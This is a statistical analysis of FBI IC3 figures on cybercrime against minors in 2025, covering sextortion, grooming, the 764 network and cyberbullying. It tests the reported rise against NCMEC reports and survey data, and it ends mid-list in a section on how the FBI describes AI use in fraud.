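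Suppose classmates mock a girl's clothes in a group chat. If it happens once, it is neither harassment nor a threat of violence under IC3's definitions. If they send her abusive messages every day for a month, it is harassment. If one of them writes that he will beat her up on Friday, that is a threat of violence. If he says he will do it unless she pays him, IC3 would class the complaint as extortion, because its definition of threats of violence excludes threats made in the course of extortion.

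These definitions are for sorting complaints, and a complaint can fit one without describing a federal crime. For example, repeated conduct that merely annoys someone can count as harassment. The school or the local police are more likely than the FBI to handle a dispute between pupils at one school. The FBI has more reason to get involved when the offender is in another state or country, or belongs to an organised group.

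In the under-20 group, complaints of harassment and threats rose from a very low base of 666 in 2024 to 2,335 in 2025. Most children who are bullied online probably never complain to the FBI, so a small change in how many do could have a large effect on the figures. Threats of violence also rose among complainants of all ages, from 1,360 to 4,826.

### How grooming turns into sextortion

Grooming can take much longer than financial sextortion because the offender wants the child's trust first. He offers attention, sympathy or gifts, and the child may come to think of him as a close friend or a boyfriend. He makes sexual requests later, when refusing would seem to put the relationship at risk.

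Federal prosecutors described one such case before the sentencing of Kyle Spitze, a 27-year-old from Tennessee. According to ABC News' *'Most prolific' member of online extremist network 764 sentenced to 77 years in prison* (2026), he met a 12-year-old girl on a social media platform. He flattered her and told her she was his girlfriend, as he told many of his victims. He persuaded her to send sexual videos of herself. Later he threatened her, and his demands became worse.

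Grooming becomes sextortion when the offender makes the first threat. Before then, a child may believe she is in a relationship and see nothing to report. Afterwards, she has the same reasons to stay silent as a boy facing a demand for money, and she may also feel attached to the person threatening her. In these cases, the offender usually wants more images or more control. The FBI says some offenders threaten violence as well as exposure.

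Some offenders never need to threaten the child, because the child still trusts them. These cases are among the least likely to be reported to IC3, at least until an adult discovers what is happening.

Of the three drivers the FBI named, grooming has the weakest support in its figures. Grooming complaints without extortion probably go under "Other", which rose from 318 to 2,159 in the under-20 group. But in 2024 IC3 still had a separate crime type for crimes against children, with 1,367 complaints from people under 20. In 2025 such complaints had to go under another type, and "Other" was one of the few that fit, so some of its rise may come from the change in categories.

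### 764 and the Com

Spitze belonged to 764, the network the FBI names in its 2025 report. 764's members combine grooming, sextortion and bullying. They befriend vulnerable teenagers, often girls, then blackmail or otherwise pressure them into producing sexual images, hurting themselves or harming animals, sometimes on live video. Members use the recordings for further blackmail and share them to gain status within the network.

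Bradley Cadenhead, then a 15-year-old in Texas, started 764 in 2021 and named it after the first three digits of his ZIP code. ABC News reported that most of its followers are young themselves.

The FBI issued several public warnings about such networks in 2025. The first, on 6 March, was about violent groups that seek out minors and other vulnerable people online, in the United States and abroad. On 23 July it published three more about a wider online network called the Com, short for "The Community". Two of these deal with Hacker Com and In Real Life Com, which the FBI calls the Com's cyber-criminal and violent subsets. All three titles include the phrase "rising threat to youth online", and the main warning's title also lists theft, extortion and violence.

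The FBI published these warnings months before it had complaint totals for 2025, so its view that the danger to young people was growing must have come at least partly from other sources, such as its own investigations.

The number of investigations has also grown. In May 2025 David Scott, an FBI assistant director, said the bureau was conducting more than 250 investigations into 764, according to ABC News' *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'* (2025). By August 2026 the FBI had more than 450 open cases involving what it calls "nihilistic violent extremism", nearly twice as many as a year earlier.

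The May 2025 figure covers only 764, while the August 2026 figure covers a broader category that includes 764 and other groups that glorify self-harm, animal abuse and mass murder. The two figures therefore don't show that investigations into 764 rose from 250 to 450. The near doubling within the broader category is a fairer comparison, but it also depends on how many agents the FBI assigns to this work and which cases it puts in the category.

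The FBI and the Justice Department have charged dozens of people over crimes connected with 764 or similar networks in recent years. Spitze pleaded guilty in late 2024 to several charges involving child sexual abuse material and animal cruelty. In August 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 77 years in prison, which CBS News' *Member of online extremist network "764" gets record 77 years in prison* (2026) called a record. Prosecutors said two of his victims had taken their own lives, and argued that other members and imitators needed to see severe punishment.

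The same case led to a second conviction. While Spitze was in jail, he asked his father to help him communicate with at least one victim. His father contacted her and told her to delete evidence. He later pleaded guilty to tampering with a victim and was sentenced to nearly six years.

Spitze claimed online to have groomed more than 2,600 people. He may have exaggerated, since members gain status from such claims, but if even a small fraction of that number is real, one investigation can involve dozens of victims. The FBI could know about these victims even if few of them had filed a complaint with IC3.

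## The objection that complaint counts cannot measure the rise

A sceptic can accept everything the FBI says about sextortion and 764 and still doubt that its complaint totals show a rise among minors. The bureau published no 2024 figure for minors, and in 2025 it recorded ages for more complaints and rearranged its categories. Victims may also have become more willing to report. The FBI does not publish the adjusted figures in this section, which are calculated from its tables.

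### No 2024 figure for minors

Without a 2024 count of complaints from minors, the closest substitute is the 74 percent rise in complaints from people under 20. That substitute is weak because 18- and 19-year-olds filed 18,086 of the group's 31,254 complaints in 2025.

Those young adults could account for the whole increase only if minors filed 13,168 complaints in both years. In that case, complaints from 18- and 19-year-olds almost quadrupled from 4,825 in 2024, while complaints from people in their twenties rose by only 57 percent. If complaints from 18- and 19-year-olds also rose by 57 percent, minors filed about 6,500 complaints in 2024 and twice as many in 2025. The substitute could therefore understate the rise among minors as easily as overstate it.

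The FBI's 2024 report does contain a table of extortion and sextortion complaints by age, but the numbers can't be right. The age bands add up to 97,327 complaints, while the FBI gives the total as 54,936 and received only 86,415 extortion complaints of every kind. The table also puts losses among people over 60 at $724 million, although the stated total for all ages is $33.5 million. The table probably contains figures for something else.

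### More complaints came with an age

The FBI had an age for 63 percent of complaints in 2024 (542,713 of 859,532) and 78 percent in 2025 (789,768 of 1,008,597). The higher share in 2025 accounts for part of the growth in every age group.

Phishing complaints from people under 20 rose sevenfold in 2025, but most of that rise must come from the FBI's age tables covering a larger share of complaints. The tables covered about 17 percent of phishing complaints in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025. Phishing complaints from people of all ages fell by 1 percent in 2025.

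A simple correction is to assume that complaints without an age came from the same mix of ages as the rest. People under 20 filed 3.32 percent of the complaints with a known age in 2024 and 3.96 percent in 2025. Applying those shares to all complaints gives about 28,500 from people under 20 in 2024 and 39,900 in 2025, a rise of 40 percent instead of 74 percent.

The result depends heavily on whether complaints from the United Kingdom are included. IC3 received 102,692 of them in 2024, about 15 times as many as from Canada, the next country on the list, but only 4,106 in 2025. The FBI doesn't explain the 2024 figure. If none of the UK complaints included an age, they aren't evidence of how Americans filled in the form, and it makes sense to leave them out. The rise among people under 20 is then about 58 percent.

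There is some evidence for leaving them out. The number of complaints without an age fell by 97,990 between 2024 and 2025, and the number from the UK fell by 98,586. The similarity could be a coincidence, but one would expect it if the UK complaints had arrived without ages.

IC3's website also has figures for individual states, and one set exactly matches Alabama's complaints and losses for people over 60. In the FBI's 2024 figures for that state, about 71 percent of complaints included an age, close to the national share of 72 percent once the UK complaints are removed. Complaints from people under 20 rose 59 percent in the FBI's 2025 figures, from 248 to 394, but the same correction reduces that rise to 36 percent. One state isn't enough to determine the national figure, but the result suggests that missing ages exaggerate the rise even where no foreign complaints are involved.

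The rise would disappear entirely only if people under 20 had filed about 7 percent of the 2024 complaints that gave no age, twice their share of the complaints that gave one. Leaving out the UK complaints raises that figure to 10 percent. Teenagers may well be more likely to skip a question about age, but they would have had to do so disproportionately in 2024 and then stop in 2025.

### The correction matters most for extortion

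The same correction applies to each crime type. The table below covers complaints from people under 20. Its last column is based on the assumption that complaints missing from the age tables had the same age mix as other complaints of the same type.

| Crime type | Share with an age, 2024 | Share with an age, 2025 | Published rise | Adjusted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 54% | 94% | 100% | 16% |
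| Harassment/stalking | 64% | 90% | 233% | 137% |
| Threats of violence | 90% | 90% | 331% | 331% |
| Personal data breach | 70% | 87% | 95% | 56% |

Correcting for missing ages doesn't shrink the rise in threats of violence, because the FBI had ages for the same share of those complaints in both years. Harassment complaints still more than double after the correction. The FBI's claim about cyberbullying therefore holds up fairly well, although the numbers are small.

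Extortion is a much bigger problem for the FBI's figures, because it accounts for half of the published increase among people under 20. Extortion complaints from all ages rose by only 3 percent in 2025, but they rose by at least 95 percent in every age band below 60 and fell by 28 percent among people aged 60 and over. Most of that apparent growth must come from the drop in complaints listed without an age, from 39,341 in 2024 to 4,959 in 2025.

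The size of the rise in extortion complaints from people under 20 depends on what share of the 39,341 complaints they filed. If they filed about 14 percent, the same share as of the other extortion complaints, the rise is 16 percent. If they filed 19 percent, there was no rise. If they filed only 7 percent, the rise is about 50 percent.

The cryptocurrency figures suggest that the lower share may be more accurate. Extortion complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency fell from 47,054 in 2024 to 23,797 in 2025, so one kind of extortion, perhaps threats demanding Bitcoin from adults, seems to have become much less common. This kind was probably never common among children. Minors filed 5,151 extortion complaints in 2025, and at most 950 of those could have mentioned cryptocurrency, because only 950 complaints from minors mentioned it across all crime types. If many of the complaints with no age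 came from adults facing demands for cryptocurrency, the correction adds too many teenagers to the 2024 figure.

Extortion complaints that did not mention cryptocurrency rose from 39,361 to 65,332, or 66 percent. Gaps in the age tables can't distort this comparison because it doesn't use ages. But it includes adults and assumes that analysts applied the cryptocurrency label the same way in both years. The FBI doesn't publish extortion complaints by both age and cryptocurrency, which would show who dropped out of the count. Without that breakdown, the rise appears to be more than 16 percent but less than 100 percent.

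### Crimes Against Children became a label

Complaints about crimes against children appear to have risen by 62 percent, from 4,472 to 7,239, but that figure is unreliable because the category changed from a crime type to a descriptor.

Under the old system, if a blackmailer demanded $200 from a boy, an analyst had to classify the complaint as either extortion or Crimes Against Children. If the analyst chose extortion, the complaint didn't count toward the children's total. Under the new system, it can count in both categories. The 7,239 complaints may therefore include many that the FBI would have counted only as extortion a year earlier.

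The definition of Crimes Against Children also changed. In 2024 it covered "anything related to the exploitation of children", with no mention of sexual abuse or an age limit. The FBI seems inconsistent about whether to compare the figures. Its national three-year table has an asterisk instead of a 2025 figure for the category, but its table for people aged 60 and over puts the 94 complaints from 2025 next to the 25 from 2024.

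The change also distorts the trend in extortion. In 2024, people under 20 filed 6,540 extortion complaints and 1,367 complaints under the old crime type. If all 1,367 would have counted as extortion under the 2025 rules, the 2024 total would be 7,907, and the rise to 13,110 in 2025 would be 66 percent instead of 100 percent.

This is an upper limit for complaints with a known age, since some of the 1,367 would have been counted in other categories. In the FBI's single-state table for 2025, which appears to be Alabama's, 56 percent of the complaints with the new label were extortion and the rest were "Other". If the 1,367 had split the same way, the national rise in extortion would be about 80 percent.

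Alabama's other totals show the same movement between categories. Extortion complaints there rose by 136 in 2025, and 68 of that year's extortion complaints had the children's label. "Other" complaints rose by 28, but 54 of that year's total had the label, so the category would have fallen without them. Some of the 68 might have counted as extortion under the old rules too, so the rule change accounts for at most half of the state's rise in extortion.

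Alabama isn't a typical state in this respect. It accounted for 5.6 percent of the country's Crimes Against Children complaints in 2024, but less than 1 percent of all complaints. Its count of Crimes Against Children complaints then fell from 250 to 122 while the national count rose. The split between extortion and "Other" could be quite different in other states.

The calculation that most weakens the FBI's case combines this change with the missing ages. Only 1,691 of the 4,472 Crimes Against Children complaints in 2024 included an age, and people under 20 filed 81 percent of those. If they filed the same share of the rest, they filed about 3,600 in total. Moving 56 percent of these into extortion, as in Alabama, and adding them to the age-adjusted extortion figure gives about 14,000 for 2024, compared with an adjusted figure of 13,900 for 2025. On these assumptions, extortion complaints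 from young people didn't rise.

That result depends on one unusual state and on an assumption that the cryptocurrency figures cast doubt on. It still shows that the published doubling is weak evidence of how much cybercrime against minors rose.

However, the new label cannot explain the rise in total complaints from people under 20, because that total counts each complaint once, whatever its crime type. It also does not explain the growth in the types that could have absorbed the old category. Extortion, harassment, threats, "Other" and Crimes Against Children together accounted for 8,891 complaints from people under 20 in 2024. In 2025, the four remaining types accounted for 17,604, or 98 percent more. Moving complaints between these types does not affect that comparison, although missing ages do.

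### Did the complaint form change?

If IC3 added its required question about being 17 or younger in late 2024 or during 2025, it would have begun identifying children whose complaints previously had no age. The number of complaints from minors would then rise even if neither crime nor reporting had changed.

How ages were recorded clearly changed, although the 2025 report doesn't mention a new form. The share of extortion complaints with an age rose from 54 to 94 percent, which is hard to explain by complainants simply choosing to give their ages more often. In 2024, 31 percent of Crimes Against Children complaints came from someone recorded as under 20. In 2025, 72 percent of complaints with the new label came from someone recorded as 17 or younger.

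Part of that second jump may be circular. The new definition refers to complainants aged 17 or younger, so analysts may have been less likely to apply the label when they didn't know the complainant's age. The FBI may also have compiled its 2024 age tables differently, leaving out complaints even when it had the complainant's age. The 2024 report lists 858 cryptocurrency complaints from people under 20 in one table and 1,819 in another.

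Whether the adjusted figures overstate the rise depends on why some complaints lacked ages. If IC3 used to miss children in particular, children were more common among those complaints than among the others, and the true rise was smaller than the adjusted one. If the gaps came mainly from how the FBI compiled its tables, there is less reason to expect a bias against children. A dated copy of the 2024 form would help show which explanation is right.

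### Awareness campaigns

Campaigns can increase the number of complaints by telling victims that what happened to them is a crime and that IC3 takes reports. NC State Extension's *FBI Marks 25 Years of Cybercrime* (2026), a page from a university outreach service, attributes the long-term growth in complaints partly to "a more informed and engaged public". It does not estimate how much of the growth this explains.

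The FBI did publicize threats to young people more in 2025, issuing a warning about violent online networks in March and three about the Com in July. Its 2024 list of public warnings has only one specifically about crimes involving children, which explains that AI-generated CSAM is illegal. None of these five warnings has sextortion in its title, though the March and July warnings cover groups that use it.

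These warnings could have led more victims to file complaints, but they could also have been a response to more victims coming forward. Monthly figures would help distinguish these explanations, but the FBI publishes only annual totals. If complaints from minors jumped after 6 March or 23 July, publicity would be a likely cause, while a rise that began in January would need another explanation.

The fall in the average extortion loss among people under 20 gives the awareness explanation some support, because a campaign that encouraged people to report before paying would lower the average. But a campaign that persuaded victims not to pay would also lower it, even if the number of reports stayed the same.

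General awareness of IC3 is a less convincing explanation, because young people's complaints about ordinary consumer fraud mostly grew far more slowly than their complaints about harassment and threats. A campaign to publicize IC3 probably wouldn't produce that pattern, though a campaign about online abuse could.

Publicity about arrests can create a similar impression. Erickson and Jewell (2026), in *FBI Detroit*, reported an "uptick" in arrests of child predators and a rise in sextortion cases among children and teenagers. Marty D'Amico, a senior agent in the Detroit office, told them that the reality was more complicated than the headlines might suggest. Arrests can rise because there are more offenders, but also because there are more investigators or better evidence.

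### What victims' silence does to the trend

Shame keeps many victims from reporting, which is a good reason to think that far more minors were victims in 2025 than the FBI's figure of 13,168. But it doesn't show that the number of victims grew.

The number of complaints depends on the number of victims and the share who report. Suppose 100,000 teenagers are blackmailed in one year and 5 percent complain, producing 5,000 complaints. If 200,000 are blackmailed the next year and 5 percent complain again, complaints double to 10,000. The count misses 95 percent of the victims in both years, yet it measures the growth correctly. If the number of victims instead stays at 100,000 and the share who complain rises to 10 percent, complaints also double to 10,000, even though crime has not increased.

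Underreporting therefore distorts the trend only if the share of victims who report changes. When that share is very low, even a small change can distort it substantially. A rise from 5 to 10 percent doubles the count, while a rise from 50 to 55 percent adds only a tenth. Shame keeps many victims from reporting, which makes the FBI's totals too low and also more sensitive to anything that encourages reporting, such as a good school assembly or a widely shared news story.

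Complaints could also have grown more slowly than the crime. If offenders became more threatening in 2025, or victims more ashamed, a smaller share of victims may have reported. If the number of victims did not increase, the share who report would have had to rise by 58 percent in a single year, for example from 5 percent to 7.9 percent, to produce the 58 percent rise in complaints. That is possible, particularly if the form or the publicity changed, but nothing the FBI has published shows that it happened.

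## Whether other evidence shows the same rise

The problems with ages and categories in the FBI's tables are specific to IC3. If more children became victims in 2025, counts that don't depend on IC3's form should have risen too. NCMEC gets most of its reports from technology companies, so its figures can rise even if no child comes forward. In surveys, researchers ask young people directly what has happened to them, so the results don't depend on anyone filing a report.

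### Online enticement and the REPORT Act

In 2025, NCMEC received 1.4 million reports of online enticement, its category for both grooming and sextortion. It puts the increase from 2024 at 158 percent, while *The Work Never Stops* (2026), its early look at the same data, gives 156 percent.

Much of that increase probably comes from the REPORT Act. Until Congress passed it in 2024, companies could choose whether to report an adult who was trying to get a picture from a child. Suppose a company finds 10,000 such conversations a year and used to report 3,000 of them. It now has to report all 10,000, so its reports would more than triple even if the number of children in danger stayed the same.

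The Act also made companies report child sex trafficking. Platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, more than twelve times as many. NCMEC attributes the increase directly to the Act and considers the new figures a more realistic picture of how many children are trafficked online.

The law can't explain the whole trend in enticement, because reports were rising before it passed. The Cyberbullying Research Center's *Sextortion and Teen Suicide* cites a 300 percent increase between 2021 and 2023. But the law makes it very hard to tell how much of the 2025 increase came from a rise in crime.

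NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025) gives totals for the first six months of 2024 and 2025. Subtracting these totals from the annual totals gives rough figures for the second half of each year.

| Reports to NCMEC | Jan–Jun 2024 | Jul–Dec 2024 | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online enticement | 292,951 | about 250,000 | 518,720 | about 880,000 |
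| Financial sextortion | 13,842 | about 22,000 | 23,593 | about 26,000 |
| Sadistic online exploitation | 508 | about 800 | 1,093 | about 1,900 |

Enticement reports fell slightly in late 2024, doubled in early 2025 and then rose by another 70 percent. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if companies needed several months to change their systems after the law passed. A sudden wave of grooming in 2025 would also produce it, but the timing would be a strange coincidence.

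The category is also very broad. About 6 percent of the 2025 reports concerned sextortion, and just over 800 concerned an offender who had travelled to meet a child.

NCMEC received more than 3,000 reports in 2025 of sadistic online exploitation, its term for what groups such as 764 do. That was an increase of more than 125 percent, but NCMEC says better reporting by companies drove most of it, so the rise is weaker evidence for the FBI's warnings about these groups than its size suggests.

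### Foreign users and encrypted messages

In 2025, 77 percent of CyberTipline reports involved users outside the United States, 9 percent involved users in the US, and NCMEC couldn't tell where the remaining 14 percent came from. Most reports involve users abroad because US companies must report what they find on their services wherever the user lives, and much of the world uses American social media.

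These percentages are based on where someone uploaded the material, which may not be where the victim lives. If a man in Lagos blackmails a boy in Ohio and the platform reports the man's account, the report may count as Nigerian. The US share could therefore greatly understate the share of victims who are American. NCMEC's totals cover the whole world, so they can rise because of crimes in countries that the FBI's figures barely cover.

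A few companies also have a large influence on the totals. Just over 300 companies sent reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than three quarters of the total. That total can jump if one of the five improves its detection software, or drop if one encrypts its messages, as it did in 2024 when Meta finished encrypting Messenger by default.

Other encrypted services report even less than Meta, according to AP's summary in the Daily Sitka Sentinel. Australian regulators cited by AP said Telegram and iMessage were among the platforms where children most often reported sextortion threats. NCMEC found that offenders were moving victims to private and encrypted apps faster than before. Encryption therefore hides some of any growth in these crimes, while the REPORT Act adds reports of crimes that companies used to leave unreported. No one can separate the two effects using NCMEC's figures.

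### Financial sextortion reports

NCMEC's count of financial sextortion reports is better evidence of a rise. NCMEC received more than 36,000 reports in 2024 and more than 50,000 in 2025, an increase of about 39 percent. AP/FRONTLINE reported that it had received more than 40,000 in 2026 by August. That is about 20 percent above the 2025 monthly rate if the count ran to the end of August, or about 37 percent above it if the count stopped at the end of July.

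The REPORT Act probably affected this count less than it affected enticement reports as a whole, because financial sextortion usually involves a nude picture of a child, which companies already had to report if they knew about it. The half-year figures fit this explanation. In the second half of 2025, there were about three and a half times as many enticement reports as a year earlier, but financial sextortion reports rose by less than 20 percent. The growth in 2026 is also hard to attribute to the Act, which was already in force throughout 2025.

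The largest jump, however, came during 2024, when reports rose from 13,842 in the first half to about 22,000 in the second. If reports had stayed at that second-half level, the 2025 total would have been about 44,000, so more than half of the annual increase reflects growth that had already happened by the end of 2024. The Act also passed that year, and some companies may have begun reporting threats that they had previously ignored because they hadn't found a picture.

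The increase before 2024 looks even larger, but the starting figure is unreliable. In a 2025 webinar for Children and Screens, Paul Raffile, the analyst who has counted suicides after sextortion, compared 139 reported cases in 2021 with 36,000 in 2024. NCMEC began tracking financial sextortion only in 2022, so the 2021 figure may be very low partly because nobody was looking for these cases. Raffile described both figures as cases in the United States, but the second matches NCMEC's total, which includes reports from around the world.

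Companies send most of these reports, but the count still depends partly on victims' willingness to speak. A company may learn about blackmail because a boy reports the account in the app. If publicity encourages more boys to do that, NCMEC's count can rise, just as IC3's can.

Some evidence suggests that victims became more willing to report. Reports that victims sent directly to NCMEC more than doubled in 2025, while financial sextortion reports, most of which came from companies, rose much more slowly. If the share of victims who reported had stayed the same, the two counts would probably have grown at more similar rates. But this is weak evidence at best, because the direct reports cover every kind of child sexual exploitation and encryption may have slowed the growth in what companies could detect.

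The Canadian hotline's figures for TikTok also rose. This is some evidence from outside the United States, but the figures cover only one platform, so they can't show whether sextortion in Canada rose overall.

Even with these problems, NCMEC's count is useful because its weaknesses differ from IC3's. A change to IC3's complaint form can't affect what Instagram sends to NCMEC, and the REPORT Act doesn't apply to parents who file complaints with the FBI. The FBI's sextortion count for all ages rose by about 37 percent in 2025, close to NCMEC's 39 percent rise. The two counts cover different groups of people, so the similar size of the increases is probably partly luck.

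### Sextortion in surveys

The Cyberbullying Research Center, whose researchers work at the University of Wisconsin-Eau Claire and Florida Atlantic University, has asked American students about sextortion three times:

- In 2016, 5 percent of about 5,000 middle and high school students had experienced it.
- In 2019, the figure was 5.3 percent. The Cyberbullying Research Center's *School Bullying Rates Increase by 35% from 2016 to 2019* describes a national sample of nearly 5,000 people aged 12 to 17.
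- In May 2025, it was 15.4 percent of 3,500 people aged 13 to 17.

The Cyberbullying Research Center counts threats to share intimate or embarrassing sexual images as well as explicit ones.

The 2025 survey left out 12-year-olds, who are probably less likely to be victims, but that can't explain the increase. If 12-year-olds made up a sixth of the 2019 sample, leaving them out would raise the 2019 figure to only about 6.4 percent, even if none of them had experienced sextortion. A change in the questions could have a larger effect. The Center calls the 2019 survey a replication of the first, but doesn't describe the 2025 survey that way.

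A tripling since 2019 would be a very large rise, but the survey doesn't show when it happened, so all of it could have come by 2023. The researchers also did the survey in May 2025, so it covers at most the first five months of the year in the FBI's report.

AP's "nine times more likely" figure for suicide attempts comes from the same researchers, but they reported that figure for seriously considering suicide. They reported that victims were nearly twelve times more likely to have planned suicide and more than nineteen times more likely to have attempted it.

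Those figures allow a rough check on the tripling. If victims had always been nineteen times as likely as others to attempt suicide, and sextortion caused the whole difference, the rise from 5.3 to 15.4 percent would have almost doubled the number of attempts among all teenagers. But *Youth Health in Focus* (2026), a report on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's national survey of high school students, found that fewer students attempted suicide in 2025 than in 2023, and fewer reported an injury from an attempt in 2025 than in 2015. Other things may have pushed attempts down at the same time. More likely, much of the link between sextortion and suicide attempts comes from problems victims already had, or the number of victims did not triple.

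Thorn's annual survey shows a small fall instead. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17 online in November and early December 2025. Four percent said that someone had tried to make them do something by threatening to show a sexual image of them to another person or post it online, down from 6 percent in 2023. Among teenagers, the figure fell from 8 to 6 percent.

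Thorn changed its definition of a "sexual image" between 2023 and 2025, which could account for the fall. The 2023 definition included images that showed the child nude, only partly clothed or in a sexual pose, while the 2025 definition included only those that showed the child nude or mostly nude. A girl blackmailed over a picture in her underwear might have answered yes in 2023 and no in 2025. The figure for teenage girls dropped from 10 to 6 percent, while that for teenage boys stayed at 6 percent.

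The sample is also small for such a rare experience. Four percent of 1,003 is about 40 children, and too few of them faced a demand for money to support conclusions about financial sextortion. The share affected fell from 9 to 3 percent among Hispanic children and from 5 to 1 percent among Black children, but rose slightly among white children. There is no obvious reason why offenders would have changed their targets so abruptly, so the difference may come from who happened to take part.

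Thorn and the Cyberbullying Research Center both asked respondents whether they had ever experienced sextortion, which makes a recent rise hard to see. Suppose 2 percent of teenagers become victims for the first time each year. After three years, 6 percent have been victims. If the yearly rate had doubled to 4 percent in the third year, the total would be 8 percent, only a third higher. Thorn surveyed 657 teenagers in 2025, too few to tell 6 percent from 8 percent reliably.

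Even the overall level of sextortion is uncertain. In the separate survey it published in 2025, Thorn found that 20 percent of teenage respondents had experienced sextortion, more than three times the figure for teenagers in its annual survey. Thorn suggests that the respondents' ages, the order of the questions and guesses about the offender's motive may explain part of the gap. Comparisons between different surveys are therefore very weak evidence of a trend, and setting the 20 percent beside the Cyberbullying Research Center's 5.3 percent could make the rise look even larger.

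Sextortion probably rose between 2019 and 2025, because the survey covering the whole period and NCMEC's reports both suggest an increase. The evidence for a rise during 2025 itself is weaker and comes mostly from NCMEC. It is consistent with an increase in financial sextortion of perhaps a few tens of percent, and gives little reason to believe that the number of victims doubled. There is no comparable count of reports for 2024 and 2025 for sextortion involving demands for more pictures, which girls face more often.

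### Grooming in surveys

Thorn has asked children about sexual contact online since 2019, in much the same way each year. Its term "online sexual interaction" covers receiving sexual messages or nude pictures, being asked for a nude picture, and being pressured to appear on camera in a sexual way. The table shows the share of children aged 9 to 17 who had ever had each experience. The figures for earlier years are calculated from the changes Thorn reports, so they may be off by a percentage point.

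| Experience | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any online sexual interaction | 33% | 35% | 27% |
| One with someone the child believed was an adult | 25% | 29% | 22% |
| Being asked for a nude picture or video | 18% | 21% | 16% |
| Being asked to appear nude or sexually on camera | 12% | 15% | 10% |
| Being bullied online | 24% | 36% | 29% |

The figure in the second row fell by 7 points in 2025. It should have risen if grooming had increased sharply that year. The figure includes children who receive one crude message from a stranger and may miss a child groomed by a man pretending to be 15. That makes it an imperfect measure of grooming, but it was equally imperfect in 2024.

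The fall is too steep to be entirely real, however. Among boys, the share who had ever had a sexual interaction with a believed adult dropped from 31 to 19 percent. Only about a ninth of boys in this age range turn 18 in a year. Even if all of them had had such an interaction, and no younger boy had a first one, the share could have fallen by only about 11 points. At least part of the 12-point fall must therefore come from differences between the two samples or in how the boys answered.

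Thorn's survey methods may have affected its results. Thorn recruits children through their parents, who come from panels of people who signed up to take surveys, so the sample isn't random, although Thorn weights it to match the US population. Thorn also removed suspected bots and people who weren't paying attention from the 2025 sample. If it was less strict in earlier years, some "yes" answers from those years may have come from people clicking at random. Children in strict or unsupportive homes may be less likely to take part in any year, which would make the true level higher than Thorn's figures.

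The changes also differ between platforms. The share of Roblox users who had experienced an online sexual interaction there with someone they believed was an adult rose from 2 percent in 2020 to 6 percent in 2025, while the shares for Snapchat and Instagram each fell by 3 percentage points. On TikTok, the share of users who had experienced any online sexual interaction fell from 14 percent in 2024 to 10 percent in 2025, while Canadian reports of sextortion on the platform jumped. A parent or police officer who mostly hears about one platform could easily misjudge the overall trend.

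Thorn found that children aged 9 to 12 were less likely than in past years to tell anyone about an online sexual interaction or look for help offline, which counts against the idea that children have simply become more open. If the same were true of teenagers, reports would tend to understate any rise. But most complaints IC3 receives from minors probably come from teenagers, so the change among younger children may have had little effect on its figures.

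There is no good evidence outside IC3 that grooming rose in 2025. Enticement reports to NCMEC more than doubled, but the REPORT Act could account for most of the increase. The only survey with figures for both years shows a fall that is partly an artefact. Neither source rules out a moderate rise.

### Cyberbullying in surveys

Surveys disagree about cyberbullying even more than about sextortion. In the Cyberbullying Research Center's surveys, the share of students who had been cyberbullied in the previous 30 days roughly doubled, from 16.5 percent in 2016 to 32.7 percent in 2025, according to CACF, a child-protection website that quotes the Center. Bright Defense's *Cyberbullying Statistics* gives 23.2 percent for 2021 and 26.5 percent for 2023, which appear to come from the same series. In the 2025 survey, more than 58 percent of students aged 13 to 17 said they had been cyberbullied at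 some point.

*Fast Facts*, from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, adds that 16 percent of the teenagers admitted to cyberbullying someone else in 2025, a share that had also more than doubled in a decade. People have little reason to exaggerate their own bad behaviour, so it is less likely that victims have only become quicker to call something bullying. But teenagers may also have become more willing to call their own behaviour bullying.

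The CDC's cyberbullying figures hardly changed over most of the same period. The agency surveys a nationally representative sample of high school students every two years. Its *2025 and 2027 National Youth Risk Behavior Survey* counts students who were bullied through texting, Instagram, Facebook or other social media in the previous 12 months. The share of students bullied this way stayed at about 15 or 16 percent from 2013 to 2023, according to *Cyberbullying in U.S. Youth*, a dashboard based on official data.

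The two series can't both be measuring the same thing. In 2023, the Cyberbullying Research Center found that 26.5 percent of students had been cyberbullied in the previous month, while the CDC found that 16 percent had been bullied online in the previous year. Anyone bullied in the last month has also been bullied in the last year, so the CDC's figure should have been higher. The Center includes younger students, who may be bullied more, but that probably can't account for such a large gap, and the wording of the questions seems a more likely explanation.

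The CDC repeated its survey in 2025. Its main report on the results largely leaves out violence, according to Education Week's *CDC's Latest Youth Behavior Report Offers a Narrower Look at Teen Health*, but the data on the agency's website still includes many of the omitted measures. A 2025 figure for online bullying would be especially useful because the CDC asks only about the previous 12 months, so the answers can show a recent change sooner than answers about whether something has ever happened.

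In Thorn's annual survey, the share of children who had ever been bullied online fell from 36 percent in 2024 to 29 percent in 2025, but was still above the 24 percent recorded in 2020. The fall is hard to believe for the same reason as the fall in sexual interactions, which is that an experience a child has already had doesn't go away. The rise since 2020 is more believable because it covers a longer period, though it could also come from differences between samples.

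Cyberbullying may well have become more common over the past decade, but none of these surveys shows a jump like the one in IC3's figures. Even in the Cyberbullying Research Center's series, which has the steepest rise, the share of students bullied in the previous month grew by less than a quarter between 2023 and 2025. IC3's harassment complaints from people under 20 more than doubled in one year, even after correction for missing ages. Most of that increase must therefore come from a larger share of victims complaining to the FBI, or from a rise in serious harassment that general questions about bullying don't pick up. The same may be true of threats of violence, which these surveys don't separate from milder kinds of bullying.

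## What the FBI said about AI

The FBI blamed the rise in cybercrime against minors on sextortion, cyberbullying and online grooming, and did not name artificial intelligence as a cause. Its report does not mention AI on the page about minors or in the description of sextortion, and covers AI in a separate chapter about fraud.

The omission is weak evidence of what the FBI believes, because its text on minors is only three sentences long. Its description of sextortion is longer and would have been a natural place to mention AI, but the FBI doesn't say that the picture a blackmailer claims to have could be fake, although it had warned the public about fakes in 2023.

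### The chapter on AI

The FBI describes how criminals use AI in four kinds of fraud:

- Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to divert a company's payments. Chatbots can write the emails, and a cloned voice can ask for the money.
- Romance scams, in which chatbots write the fake profile and the conversation. The FBI includes "distress" calls here, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble.
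- Employment fraud, in which applicants fake their voices in online job interviews, usually to get into the employer's computer network.
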